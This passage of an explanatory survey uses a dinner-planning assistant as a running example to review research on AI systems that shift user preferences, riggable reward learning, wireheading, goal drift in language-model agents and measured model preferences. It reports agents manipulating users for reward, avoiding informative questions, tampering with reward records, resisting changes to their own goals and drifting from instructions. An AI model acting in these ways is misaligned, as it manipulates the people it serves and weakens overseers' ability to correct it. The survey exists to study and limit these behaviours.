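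These designs don't require deception, unlike the experiments with swapped faces and invisible choices, but they do require a record of every question and when the assistant asked it. With that record, the assistant can include a temporary effect of each question in its choice rule and give less weight to Maya's behaviour until the effect has had time to fade. If the experiments show that questions also change later answers, the effect belongs in the transition rule too, because frequent questions would then cause some of the drift the assistant is trying to track.

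## When the learner gains by changing what it learns

So far, the assistant has changed Maya's preferences only as a side effect of asking about them. If its reward depends on the preferences it is still learning, it can gain by changing them on purpose. Suppose it scores itself by how well her dinners match its current model of her tastes. Frozen pizza is easy to supply, but noodles are hard because the shop is often full. If the assistant can get Maya to say that she prefers pizza, it will score higher every evening after that. It can end up manipulating her without being programmed to, because it only has to maximise its score and foresee the effects of its suggestions.

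### Avoiding the question

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes how an agent's current values can influence which values it learns later. In his example, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should bake cakes and a 50% chance that it should cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first.

Suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer would be "cake". It then won't ask, because it scores higher by not asking. If it asks, it will value only cake, so it will bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it remains evenly divided, causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

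A Bayesian learner can't avoid a fact in this way, because if it knows what tomorrow's evidence will show, it should already believe that today. Armstrong considers a similar rule for values, "conservation of expected ethics". Under this rule, the probability that a given utility function is right, averaged over the answers the agent might get, must be the same whatever the agent does.

The rule still allows some manipulation. Suppose the agent can produce cakes or deaths, either three of the easier one or one of the harder one, but doesn't yet know which is easier. A reliable source offers to tell it whether the right goal is the easy one or the hard one, and the agent expects to hear "the hard one". It therefore expects to score 1 if it listens and 1.5 if it doesn't. Either way, cake and death each keep a 50% probability of being the right goal, so the agent can obey the rule while avoiding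 information about which goal is right. Armstrong's stronger version requires the rule to hold given any fact. For example, if cakes turn out to be easier, the probability that cake is right must not depend on whether the agent listened.

He also describes an "indifferent" agent, which pursues one utility function before an update and another afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or blocking the switch. An indifferent assistant would have no reason to steer Maya towards pizza, but it would also have no reason to find out what she wants.

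### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. The expected reward function is the average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities.

- A process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the expected reward function.
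- It is unriggable if Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, summed over all histories and reward functions, is the same for every policy π. This must also hold from any later point in the history.
- It is uninfluenceable if P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ. The environment then determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent can only find out which environment it is in.

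Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal and brings a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. The kind of process depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Kind of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
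|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the goal if they disagree, but the child can't predict which way |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

If the assistant knows that Maya will ask for noodles on a cold evening and refuse them after a salty lunch, it can determine her answer by choosing when to ask. Its position is then like that of the child in the last row.

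An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with a reward for white winning whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward and then tries to lose.

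### Doing worse by every reward function

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an option that every reward function it is considering ranks below an available alternative. Suppose the mother would say "banker", the father would say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the agent 1 point whichever goal is right.

| Choice | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Score the agent counts |
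|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9, because it becomes a banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1, because it becomes a doctor |

Asking the father is better by 1 point under both reward functions, but the agent asks the mother because it compares 9 with 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions would always lead the agent to make one.

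They also trained simulated agents on a small grid where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and an agent lost 0.1 per step. One agent could predict that its mother would say "banker", but it went to ask her before collecting the money, so it scored 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have got by going straight there. In another test, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent never asked. It kept giving the two careers equal probability and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate of the reward but −0.1 by the correct reward function, when it could have scored 0.9.

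Their remedy is to aim at preferences that the agent cannot affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to maximise the reward that someone would have written had it never been switched on. The assistant would likewise aim at the preferences that Maya would have had without it.

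This protection makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must decide a great deal in advance. A preference tracker needs Maya's corrections to stay up to date, but an assistant that gains from particular corrections may try to get her to make them.

### When actions change the person

In the example of the parents, the child affects which answer it hears but not what either parent thinks. Carroll and colleagues model agents whose actions can change people. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts: the states of the world, s; the person's possible cognitive states, θ; the agent's actions, a; a transition rule; and a separate reward function, R_θ, for each cognitive state. The transition rule gives the probabilities

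P(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each action therefore helps determine both what happens next and the preferences by which the person will judge it. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the same reward function scores every step. When actions can change preferences, the designer has to decide which version of the person's preferences to use, and the best policy may depend on that choice.

Their main example is an AI system that can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and scores the first act of influence at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and the system acts ten times:

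| Who judges | Influence Bob every time | Leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 1,000 | 0 |

Scoring each step by Bob's current preferences rewards the system for changing them, because the change lowers the score once and raises it at every later step. Over two steps the loss and gain cancel out, and over three the net gain is 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective much like this, since each click expresses the user's preferences at that moment.

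Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the same rule favors keeping him that way. If he drifts back to his original state, the system will convert him again. Retraining may not help, because once the system has locked in his preferences, he will ask for more of the same.

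How far ahead a system plans also matters. A system that looks only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, and a short horizon leaves no time for slow forms of influence. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a long horizon will learn to avoid it.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. Their names are in the table, grouped here by their main weakness.

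| Main weakness | Notion | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Can reward unwanted influence | Real-time reward | The person at each step |
| | Final reward | The person at the end |
| | Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead |
| Gives one set of preferences authority over the rest | Initial reward | The person at the start |
| | Privileged reward | A set of preferences that the designer considers correct |
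| Treats life without the AI as the standard | Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI |
| | Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must not alter how their preferences evolve |
| | ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing |

Final reward gives the learner the most freedom to manipulate, because the person's initial objections don't count. Even with a single step, it favours converting Bob. Training chatbots on people's judgements of finished answers resembles this objective, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

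Evaluating a system by a fixed set of preferences doesn't prevent it from influencing the person either. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to write, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him writing while he is miserable.

The remaining notions are safer but may do little good. If the AI must leave Maya's preferences exactly as they would have been, it can't introduce her to a cuisine she would come to love. ParetoUD permits influence that every version of a person would accept, but in Bob's case only inaction qualifies. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations too.

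The mathematics doesn't determine which judge is right. If the −100 were a miserable first week of exercise and the +100s were the pleasure of being fit, many people would approve of the influence, but the numbers would be the same. Choosing between the eight notions therefore involves deciding which changes in a person are good.

### A model that is right because the person has changed

An accurate model no longer shows that the assistant is serving Maya well. Suppose the assistant is rewarded for predicting whether she will stop at the noodle shop, and she stops on half of evenings, at random. The best model is right only 50% of the time. But if the assistant reminds her every afternoon and prepays for her bowl until she stops on 98% of evenings, it can be right 98% of the time by always predicting a stop.

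The model could then pass all the earlier tests. Maya's visits match the predicted rate, the CUSUM alarm doesn't go off, and if she has really come to love noodles, she also passes the short test of agreement. The model is right about her current preferences. The tests only compare the model with those preferences, so they can't detect that the assistant has brought them closer to what the model predicted.

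Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show that influence can hide in this way even when the assistant gains nothing from it. In their mathematical model, a person's circumstances change at a steady speed v, and the person gradually learns the values that suit them. The assistant keeps a slightly outdated record of the person's values and pulls the person back towards it. In the long run, the two gaps are

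gap between the person and the assistant's model = v/λ

gap between the person and the values that suit their circumstances = v × (α + λ)/(λw)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the speed at which its model learns, and w is the speed at which the person adapts. The strength of the pull does not appear in the formula for the assistant's error. With their default values of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the gaps measured in time steps are as follows:

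| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Model behind the person | Person behind their circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 10 steps | 120 steps |

An engineer who checks only how well the assistant's model fits would see no difference between the three rows. The user may not notice either. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people rely on an assistant for as long as it matches their values, so they keep using one that is holding them back, which the researchers call a "trust trap". This result depends on strong assumptions, especially that some set of values is best for each person's circumstances and that people would move towards it if left alone. The researchers derived the gaps from equations rather than measuring them in people.

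### Forecasting the person without the assistant

To detect its own influence, the assistant needs an estimate of what Maya's preferences would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues call the path a person's preferences would take if the system did nothing their "natural reward evolution", and say that a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible paths. If Maya would have stopped on 50% of evenings without the assistant and now stops on 98%, its influence is 48 percentage points, regardless of how accurate its predictions are.

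Nobody can observe Maya's life both with and without the assistant, but a randomised trial like the one for measuring the effects of questions can estimate the average difference across many users. This time, the service would withhold suggestions from one group for several months. It should record both groups' preferences before the assistant makes any suggestions, because a forecast that starts from preferences the assistant has already shaped will count that earlier influence as natural.

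Kanwal and Tran cite a similar experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned people to give up Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those who gave it up followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. But giving up a service after years of use is different from never having used it, and their friends presumably stayed on Facebook. An assistant that switched itself off for a few weeks would have a similar problem, since any lasting change in Maya's tastes would continue into the weeks without it.

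"Without the assistant" also needs a definition, because Maya might instead use a rival app, ask her friends or eat whatever was nearest. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution where defining it is hardest. Even a perfect forecast would show only how much the assistant had changed her, so someone would still have to judge whether the change was welcome.

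### How much AI systems change opinions

Most evidence on AI influence concerns political opinions, which combine beliefs with preferences. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity. Much of their advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

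Something like what happens to Bob can also happen to real people when they talk to AI systems. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, depending on their instructions. Later corrections reversed the increase, which suggests the conversations mainly changed what people believed rather than what they valued.

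In all these experiments, people took part in conversations designed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a situation closer to everyday use. They had 3,160 people use a chatbot they built for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against its members' existing views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

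| | Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | Shift in support for the policy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Only 60% of the group had any conversation that mentioned basic income, although the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage this. If the whole effect came from that 60%, the average shift among them was about 0.057, still only a sixth of the shift from an open conversation.

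The comparison probably overstates the difference in lasting effects. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was probably largest. In another part of their study, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. Participants' opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, but the shift had shrunk to 0.101 three weeks later.

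Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that AI systems' success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. The field experiment supports that view for politics, but it is weaker evidence about an assistant that plans dinners, because dinner comes up every day. The assistant can also influence Maya without arguing, by choosing which restaurants she sees. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which recommender systems narrowed what people consumed without making them more satisfied.

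The persuasion experiments also don't show whether a system would learn to steer people on its own, because the researchers told each system what to argue for. The experiments show that AI systems can change people's minds, and the proofs about riggable learning show when a system would gain by doing so.

A service would need about 13,600 people in each group to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations as reliably as in the trials of questions. Measuring people's opinions beforehand greatly reduces that number.

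### Proposals for limiting influence

Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should set limits on it. Their system would maximise its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

1. It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
2. The person must largely endorse the result when looking back.
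3. It must not change the person's preferences too far or too fast.
4. It must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
5. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

To enforce the third constraint, designers would give the system an influence budget. At each step t, the system measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under its own policy, π, and under a baseline policy, π₀:

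Δ_t = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀])

Each Δ_t must stay below a speed limit, and their sum must stay within the budget. If the assistant measures Maya's preference by her weekly rate of stopping for noodles, a shift from 50% to 60% uses 10 points of the budget for every week the difference lasts.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right baseline depends on the setting. For a teaching system, it might be a human tutor instead of no help. A baseline of not intervening also works badly for someone whose life is already heading towards addiction or violence, since the system may have to change that path to help. They do not specify the size of the budget or the other tolerances.

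Another weakness of the formula is that it compares averages. Suppose Maya would end up liking noodles moderately without the assistant, but the assistant pushes her towards either loving or hating them, with an equal chance of each. The average can stay the same, so the measured influence can be zero even though the assistant is certain to change her. A budget based on the whole range of possible outcomes would count this influence.

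The endorsement constraint has the same flaw as final reward, because the system has already influenced the person who looks back. Bob, for example, would endorse his conversion. The limits on influence and false beliefs have to prevent this, so the five constraints are more useful together than separately.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence when a person's values haven't caught up with their circumstances. In their simulations, this let people adapt after a sudden change. But if the assistant updated its own model too slowly, it pulled people back toward their old values once its influence recovered, so it also had to learn faster. The researchers warn that rapid adjustments could make the system oscillate. A more basic difficulty is that the assistant would need to know which values suit Maya's circumstances, which is harder than tracking her preferences.

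A simpler safeguard is to limit what a system may say. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. The instruction would protect Maya from lies about the noodle shop's kitchen, but not from an assistant that mentioned every true point in favour of pizza and none in favour of noodles.

Users can also try to steer the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses people who spend longer on tempting content than on content they value. They can teach an algorithm what they want by skipping the tempting items, but they benefit only if they plan far enough ahead. Those who don't end up serving the algorithm's objective. In the model, a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click to reject an item, greatly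 reduces how far ahead they must plan. A button marked "I enjoyed this, but show me less of it" could do the same for Maya. The model assumes that users' interests stay fixed during each session, so the button would help her correct a misleading record of what she wants but wouldn't protect her if the assistant had changed what she wants.

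## How an agent can check its own utilities

The assistant has utilities of its own, the numbers it uses to rank possible evenings for Maya. If that ranking goes wrong, it will plan badly even with a perfect model of her tastes. For example, it might come to value punctuality so much that it hurries her past every shop. The assistant may know its own utilities no better than it knows Maya's, even though it doesn't have to observe anyone else to check them.

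### How an agent can be wrong about what it wants

Some utilities are too complex to compute. A chess program whose only goal is to win can't follow every line of play to the end, so it ranks positions by a rough score. Similarly, the assistant can't work out how tonight's dinner will affect the rest of Maya's year, so it relies on an estimate, which may be wrong even if its utility function is precisely defined.

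Other utilities refer to something outside the agent. If the assistant's goal is to do whatever Maya would want on reflection, it can't learn what she would want by reading its own code.

An agent may also know its utilities only through its own reactions. Nobody writes a list of utilities into a neural network, so its preferences appear only when it responds to a particular case. Similarly, a person may be sure they'll love a new dish, then taste it and find they don't.

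Learning can change what a goal means while its wording stays the same. The 2023 essay *The alignment stability problem* argues that this is likely in AI systems that keep learning after release, even if they never try to change their goals. Suppose the assistant's goal is that Maya should eat well. After reading a thousand articles on nutrition, it may take "well" to mean "with little salt" and rank noodles lower than before.

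### Why a drifted standard passes its own check

Suppose the assistant scores an evening as its enjoyment plus w times its punctuality, where w is a weight. Stopping for noodles has 8 points of enjoyment and 2 of punctuality, and going straight home has 3 and 9. In January w was 0.5, but by June it has drifted to 1. To check whether it should go back to 0.5, the assistant compares the evenings that the two weights would lead to.

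| Weight used for the check | Noodles (the choice at w = 0.5) | Straight home (the choice at w = 1) | Weight that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, in January | 9 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, in June | 10 | 12 | 1 |

An assistant can't detect drift in its utilities by using those same utilities to compare its plan with the alternatives. The plan that maximises a utility function always scores at least as high by that function as any other plan. The assistant will therefore pass this check whether or not its utilities have drifted, so by Bayes' rule a pass is no evidence either way.

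A self-check can still find contradictions, such as ranking noodles above curry, curry above salad and salad above noodles. But utilities can drift a long way without contradicting one another. *The alignment stability problem* notes that a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to stop its goals from changing. An agent that did this in June would protect the drifted weight instead of the original one it had in January.

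### Records, copies and outside judges

The assistant needs a standard that hasn't drifted along with its utilities. In January it could rank some sample evenings and store the ranking, then rank the same evenings again in June. Suppose noodles were above curry in January but below it in June. The assistant's utilities may have drifted, it may have ranked the two carelessly in January, or it may want the same things but know that the noodle shop has lost its cook. The two rankings show that something has changed, but not which of them, if either, is mistaken.

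A fuller record can rule out some of these explanations. If the description of each sample evening includes the price, the cook and the opening hours, news about the shop can't explain a change in the ranking. If the assistant ranks the evenings several times in January, it learns how much its answers vary by chance. It can also store its reasons and check later whether any have proved false. A difference that remains after these checks is probably a real change, but it may be an improvement.

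A frozen copy of the January assistant can apply the January standard to questions that nobody thought to store, but it also repeats the January assistant's mistakes. Copies made after the drift can't help detect it, however many of them agree.

Language models also tend to favour answers they have already given. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested 35 configurations of language models on 5,144 situations, from everyday dilemmas to AI policy decisions. Each model wrote its own answer and later chose between it and answers from the test's designers. A comparison scored 1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, −1 if it chose the other answer both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations with enough usable data preferred their own answers. Their median score was 0.79, which requires a model to choose its own answer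 in both orders at least 79% of the time. A model's own answer may fit its values better or contain more detail. Even so, approval from a copy adds little to the agent's own approval.

Unlike a record, outside judges such as Maya or the assistant's developers can decide whether a change is an improvement. But they see only what the agent does and says, and they may interpret it differently from one another. When three people labelled the values in 200 of the models' answers, their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The five automatic methods that Chetvergov and colleagues applied to the same answers also gave different results, with one finding a value in 53% of them and the other four in at least 96%.

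Judges also need a way to correct the problems they find. *The alignment stability problem* discusses corrigibility, the property of a system that lets people notice and reverse a change in its goals. The essay supports the idea but notes that designers must then get the system to balance several goals. The system's willingness to accept correction could also drift.

### Judging plans by present utilities

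An agent might also corrupt its own utilities on purpose. Suppose the assistant records a score for each evening in a file, and always takes the action it predicts will produce the highest recorded score. It would then choose writing 1,000 in the file over any dinner. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their brains.

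In *Stable Pointers to Value*, Abram Demski explains how a different design removes the incentive. The two designs choose the action a that maximises different quantities:

- the tempted agent maximises E[score recorded after a]
- the stable agent maximises E[U(what happens after a)], where U is its present utility function

If the stable agent considers writing 1,000 in the file, it predicts an evening when Maya has no dinner and the file contains 1,000. Its present utility function gives that evening a low score, so it doesn't change the file. It has no reason to rewrite the function either, because a different function would lead it to choose evenings that its present function ranks lower.

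The argument covers deliberate tampering but not accidents. If a faulty update changed the function yesterday, the agent will protect the faulty version today.

Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because the agent has a definite function for judging futures. If the assistant's goal is whatever Maya wants, it has only a list of candidate functions and their probabilities, so it may again gain by steering her towards frozen pizza. Demski's later essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that this difficulty may remain even after designers have worked out how a system can learn human values and translate them into its own concepts. Telling the system to maximise those values can still create perverse incentives as long as it is unsure what they are.

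Uncertainty is less dangerous when the agent can't influence the evidence. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that its purpose is Maya's enjoyment, which would make noodles worth 10 and salad 0, and an 80% chance that it is her health, which would make noodles worth 0 and salad 6. Salad then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, compared with 2 for noodles. If the assistant could read a reliable statement of its purpose before choosing, its expected utility would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8, so it has reason to look for one. These calculations assume that a point of enjoyment is worth as much as a point of health, which can't be established from either utility function.

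### When a choice is evidence about the chooser

Now suppose that no statement of purpose exists, so the assistant looks for clues in its own behaviour. It believes that 90% of assistants made to serve enjoyment choose noodles, and that 90% of those made to serve health choose salad. If it chose noodles, that would be evidence about its purpose:

P(enjoyment | noodles) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

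If the assistant chose salad, the probability that its purpose is to serve Maya's health would rise to about 0.97. With these figures, noodles have an expected utility of 6.9 and salad 5.8. The assistant therefore orders noodles, although it was initially 80% sure that its purpose was health. Ordering noodles would be evidence of a purpose that gives higher utility, but it can't change the assistant's purpose.

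The assistant might instead notice which way it is leaning, revise its probabilities and then compare the options. If it leans towards noodles, noodles score 6.9 and salad 1.8, and if it leans towards salad, salad scores 5.8 and noodles 0.3. The option it leans towards scores higher in both cases, so the dinner depends on the assistant's first inclination.

The solution to the puzzle depends on where the assistant's choice comes from. If the assistant calculated the choice from the original 20% and 80%, the choice contains no new information, and treating it as evidence counts those figures twice. The 90% figures are relevant only if something else influences the choice, such as a habit left over from training. The habit is evidence, but the assistant can take it into account once, before it chooses. Philosophers call a similar reply the tickle defence, because someone who has already felt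 the "tickle" of a desire learns nothing more from acting on it. The reply fails if the agent can't observe its own inclinations accurately.

### Reward as evidence about values

People often learn what they want from how things feel. De Font Reaulx defends evidentialism, the view that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", that minds represent as the target of their choices. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximise the reward itself. On the evidentialist view, the agent treats a pleasant taste more like a thermometer reading and aims for the basic value it indicates.

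This would explain why people disregard some of their own reactions. Suppose Maya is 90% sure that she likes noodles. She thinks that people who like noodles find a bowl dull 10% of the time, and people who don't like them find it dull 90% of the time. After one dull bowl, her confidence should fall to 50%. But if she has a heavy cold that makes 90% of all food taste dull, her confidence should stay at 90%, because she would probably have found the bowl dull whether or not she likes noodles.

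Critics of this idea doubt that there is a fact about a person's values for reward to be evidence of. If Maya looks forward to a new dish and it disappoints her, she seems to have learned about the dish rather than about her values. If she loves at forty what she hated at fifteen, it is simpler to say that her values changed than that she discovered them. Defenders can accept that values change. They claim only that people reason about their values as if there were a fact to discover. This can be useful even if there isn't one, just as readers can learn about Sherlock Holmes and predict what he will do next although he never existed.

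It is also unclear which reactions an agent should discount as evidence of its values. If Maya gets no pleasure from singing when she is ill, she could say that the illness hides how much she values it, or that she values singing only when she is well. Both accounts fit everything she has felt. Defenders reply that useful models often contain quantities that no amount of data can determine exactly, such as a temperature inferred from the speeds of a gas's molecules. But the remaining uncertainty about the temperature is tiny, whereas two accounts of a person's values may lead to opposite decisions. Maya then has to choose between them using her prior assumptions, which are part of what she is trying to check.

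The reward signal can drift too. If an update makes the assistant's reward depend more on punctuality, every later reward will support the wrong values, and the assistant will become more confident in them.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language model agents usually receive their goals as written instructions, so researchers can compare their behaviour with a fixed standard. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports the first comprehensive measurements of how far such agents depart from their goals over time. The agents managed a simulated share portfolio and were told either to maximise profits or to minimise the companies' carbon emissions. They then received news stories and emails that argued for the opposite goal but never ordered them to change.

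The researchers compared how much of its budget an agent invested in line with its goal in an ordinary run and under pressure. Drift is the first share minus the second, so if the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2. All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those meant to minimise emissions. Telling agents to pursue only their own goal and ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case.

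In a harder test, agents had to pursue profits for a while so that they could cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of profit-seeking. Once this phase ended, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money in line with its original goal, but after the longest phases (64 quarters) it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old shares. The other models also failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

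Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they filled the record with meaningless replies in the agent's name, drift increased with the number of replies, but they call this experiment only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They conclude that agents drift mainly by copying patterns in their own past behaviour.

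The researchers also asked each agent to state its goal at the end of a run. Models that had drifted further were more likely to state a goal that differed from their instructions, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Such an agent may act exactly in line with its stated goal, so the drift appears only when someone compares that goal with the original instructions.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) reports similar tests of newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted during 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and told it to continue for another 10 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally drifted further. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted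 better, but those of Claude and Gemini often identified the right goal without pursuing it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

All the models in that test inherited the same record, so a different one might have misled them more, or less. In a version with a longer change of goals, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept shares they should have sold. A smaller set of experiments, in which agents prioritized emergency room patients, suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

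Menon and colleagues also tested how models respond to their own records. After each model had pursued profits for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude kept pursuing profits. They may have missed the new instructions, or decided that the record was better evidence of what the user wanted. An assistant that rereads its own log to find out what it wants may similarly mistake past drift for its goal.

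### Different questions, different preferences

Nobody writes down the goals that a model acquires in training, so researchers have to infer them from its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug and stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes and used these utilities to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for answers chosen at random. Larger models were generally more consistent. But the study measured consistency on one kind of question, and another kind might produce a different ranking.

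*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compared five question formats, using the same 15 outcomes and eight models. In the first, the model chose between two outcomes, and in the second, it predicted which it would choose. In the third, it stated how much of one outcome it would trade for another. The other two were games in which the model collected points until an attached penalty became too great. One game described the penalty in numbers and the other in words.

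Hung then took the variation that distinguished one model's ranking of the outcomes from another's, and divided it into a part that changed with the format (0.196) and a part that did not (0.028):

0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028) ≈ 0.876

87.6% of the differences between the models depended on the format. In simulated data where the format had no effect, this figure exceeded 36.5% only 5% of the time.

Similar formats gave similar results. Averaged over the models, the correlation was 0.99 between choices and predicted choices, and 0.86 between the two games. But choices correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical game and −0.29 with the verbal one. A model that correctly predicts its own choices may therefore be able to predict its answers to only one kind of question.

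Some preferences were more stable than others. The models' attitudes to human oversight had a reliability of 0.894 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the 0.80 usually required for decisions about individual cases. Hung found no stable differences between models for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. Hung estimates that measuring a model's whole ranking with a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

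The 87.6% figure covers only five of the eight models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too few usable answers. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every scored question about trade-offs. Hung also had to write part of the verbal game, and acknowledges that a mistake in its wording could explain the negative correlation. The figure concerns differences between models, so it doesn't measure how stable their shared preferences are. Those preferences also changed with the format. The interaction between format and outcome accounted for 29.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 17.9% for the outcomes themselves.

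Chetvergov and colleagues found a closer match between ratings and choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the answer it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. But this link met the researchers' reliability standards in only 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data. The researchers also ranked ten basic values by their importance in the ratings, choices and free answers. The ranking from ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the one from choices, but only 0.43 with the one from free answers. No configuration had enough usable text to confirm or rule out a single set of values behind all three.

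Smaller changes in answer format also matter. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the stated values of 24 models with the values implied by their decisions in dilemmas, and finds that the match depends on whether the models may answer "equal preference" or "depends". *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair, 2026) finds only a weak correlation between the values in a model's short answers and those in its long ones.

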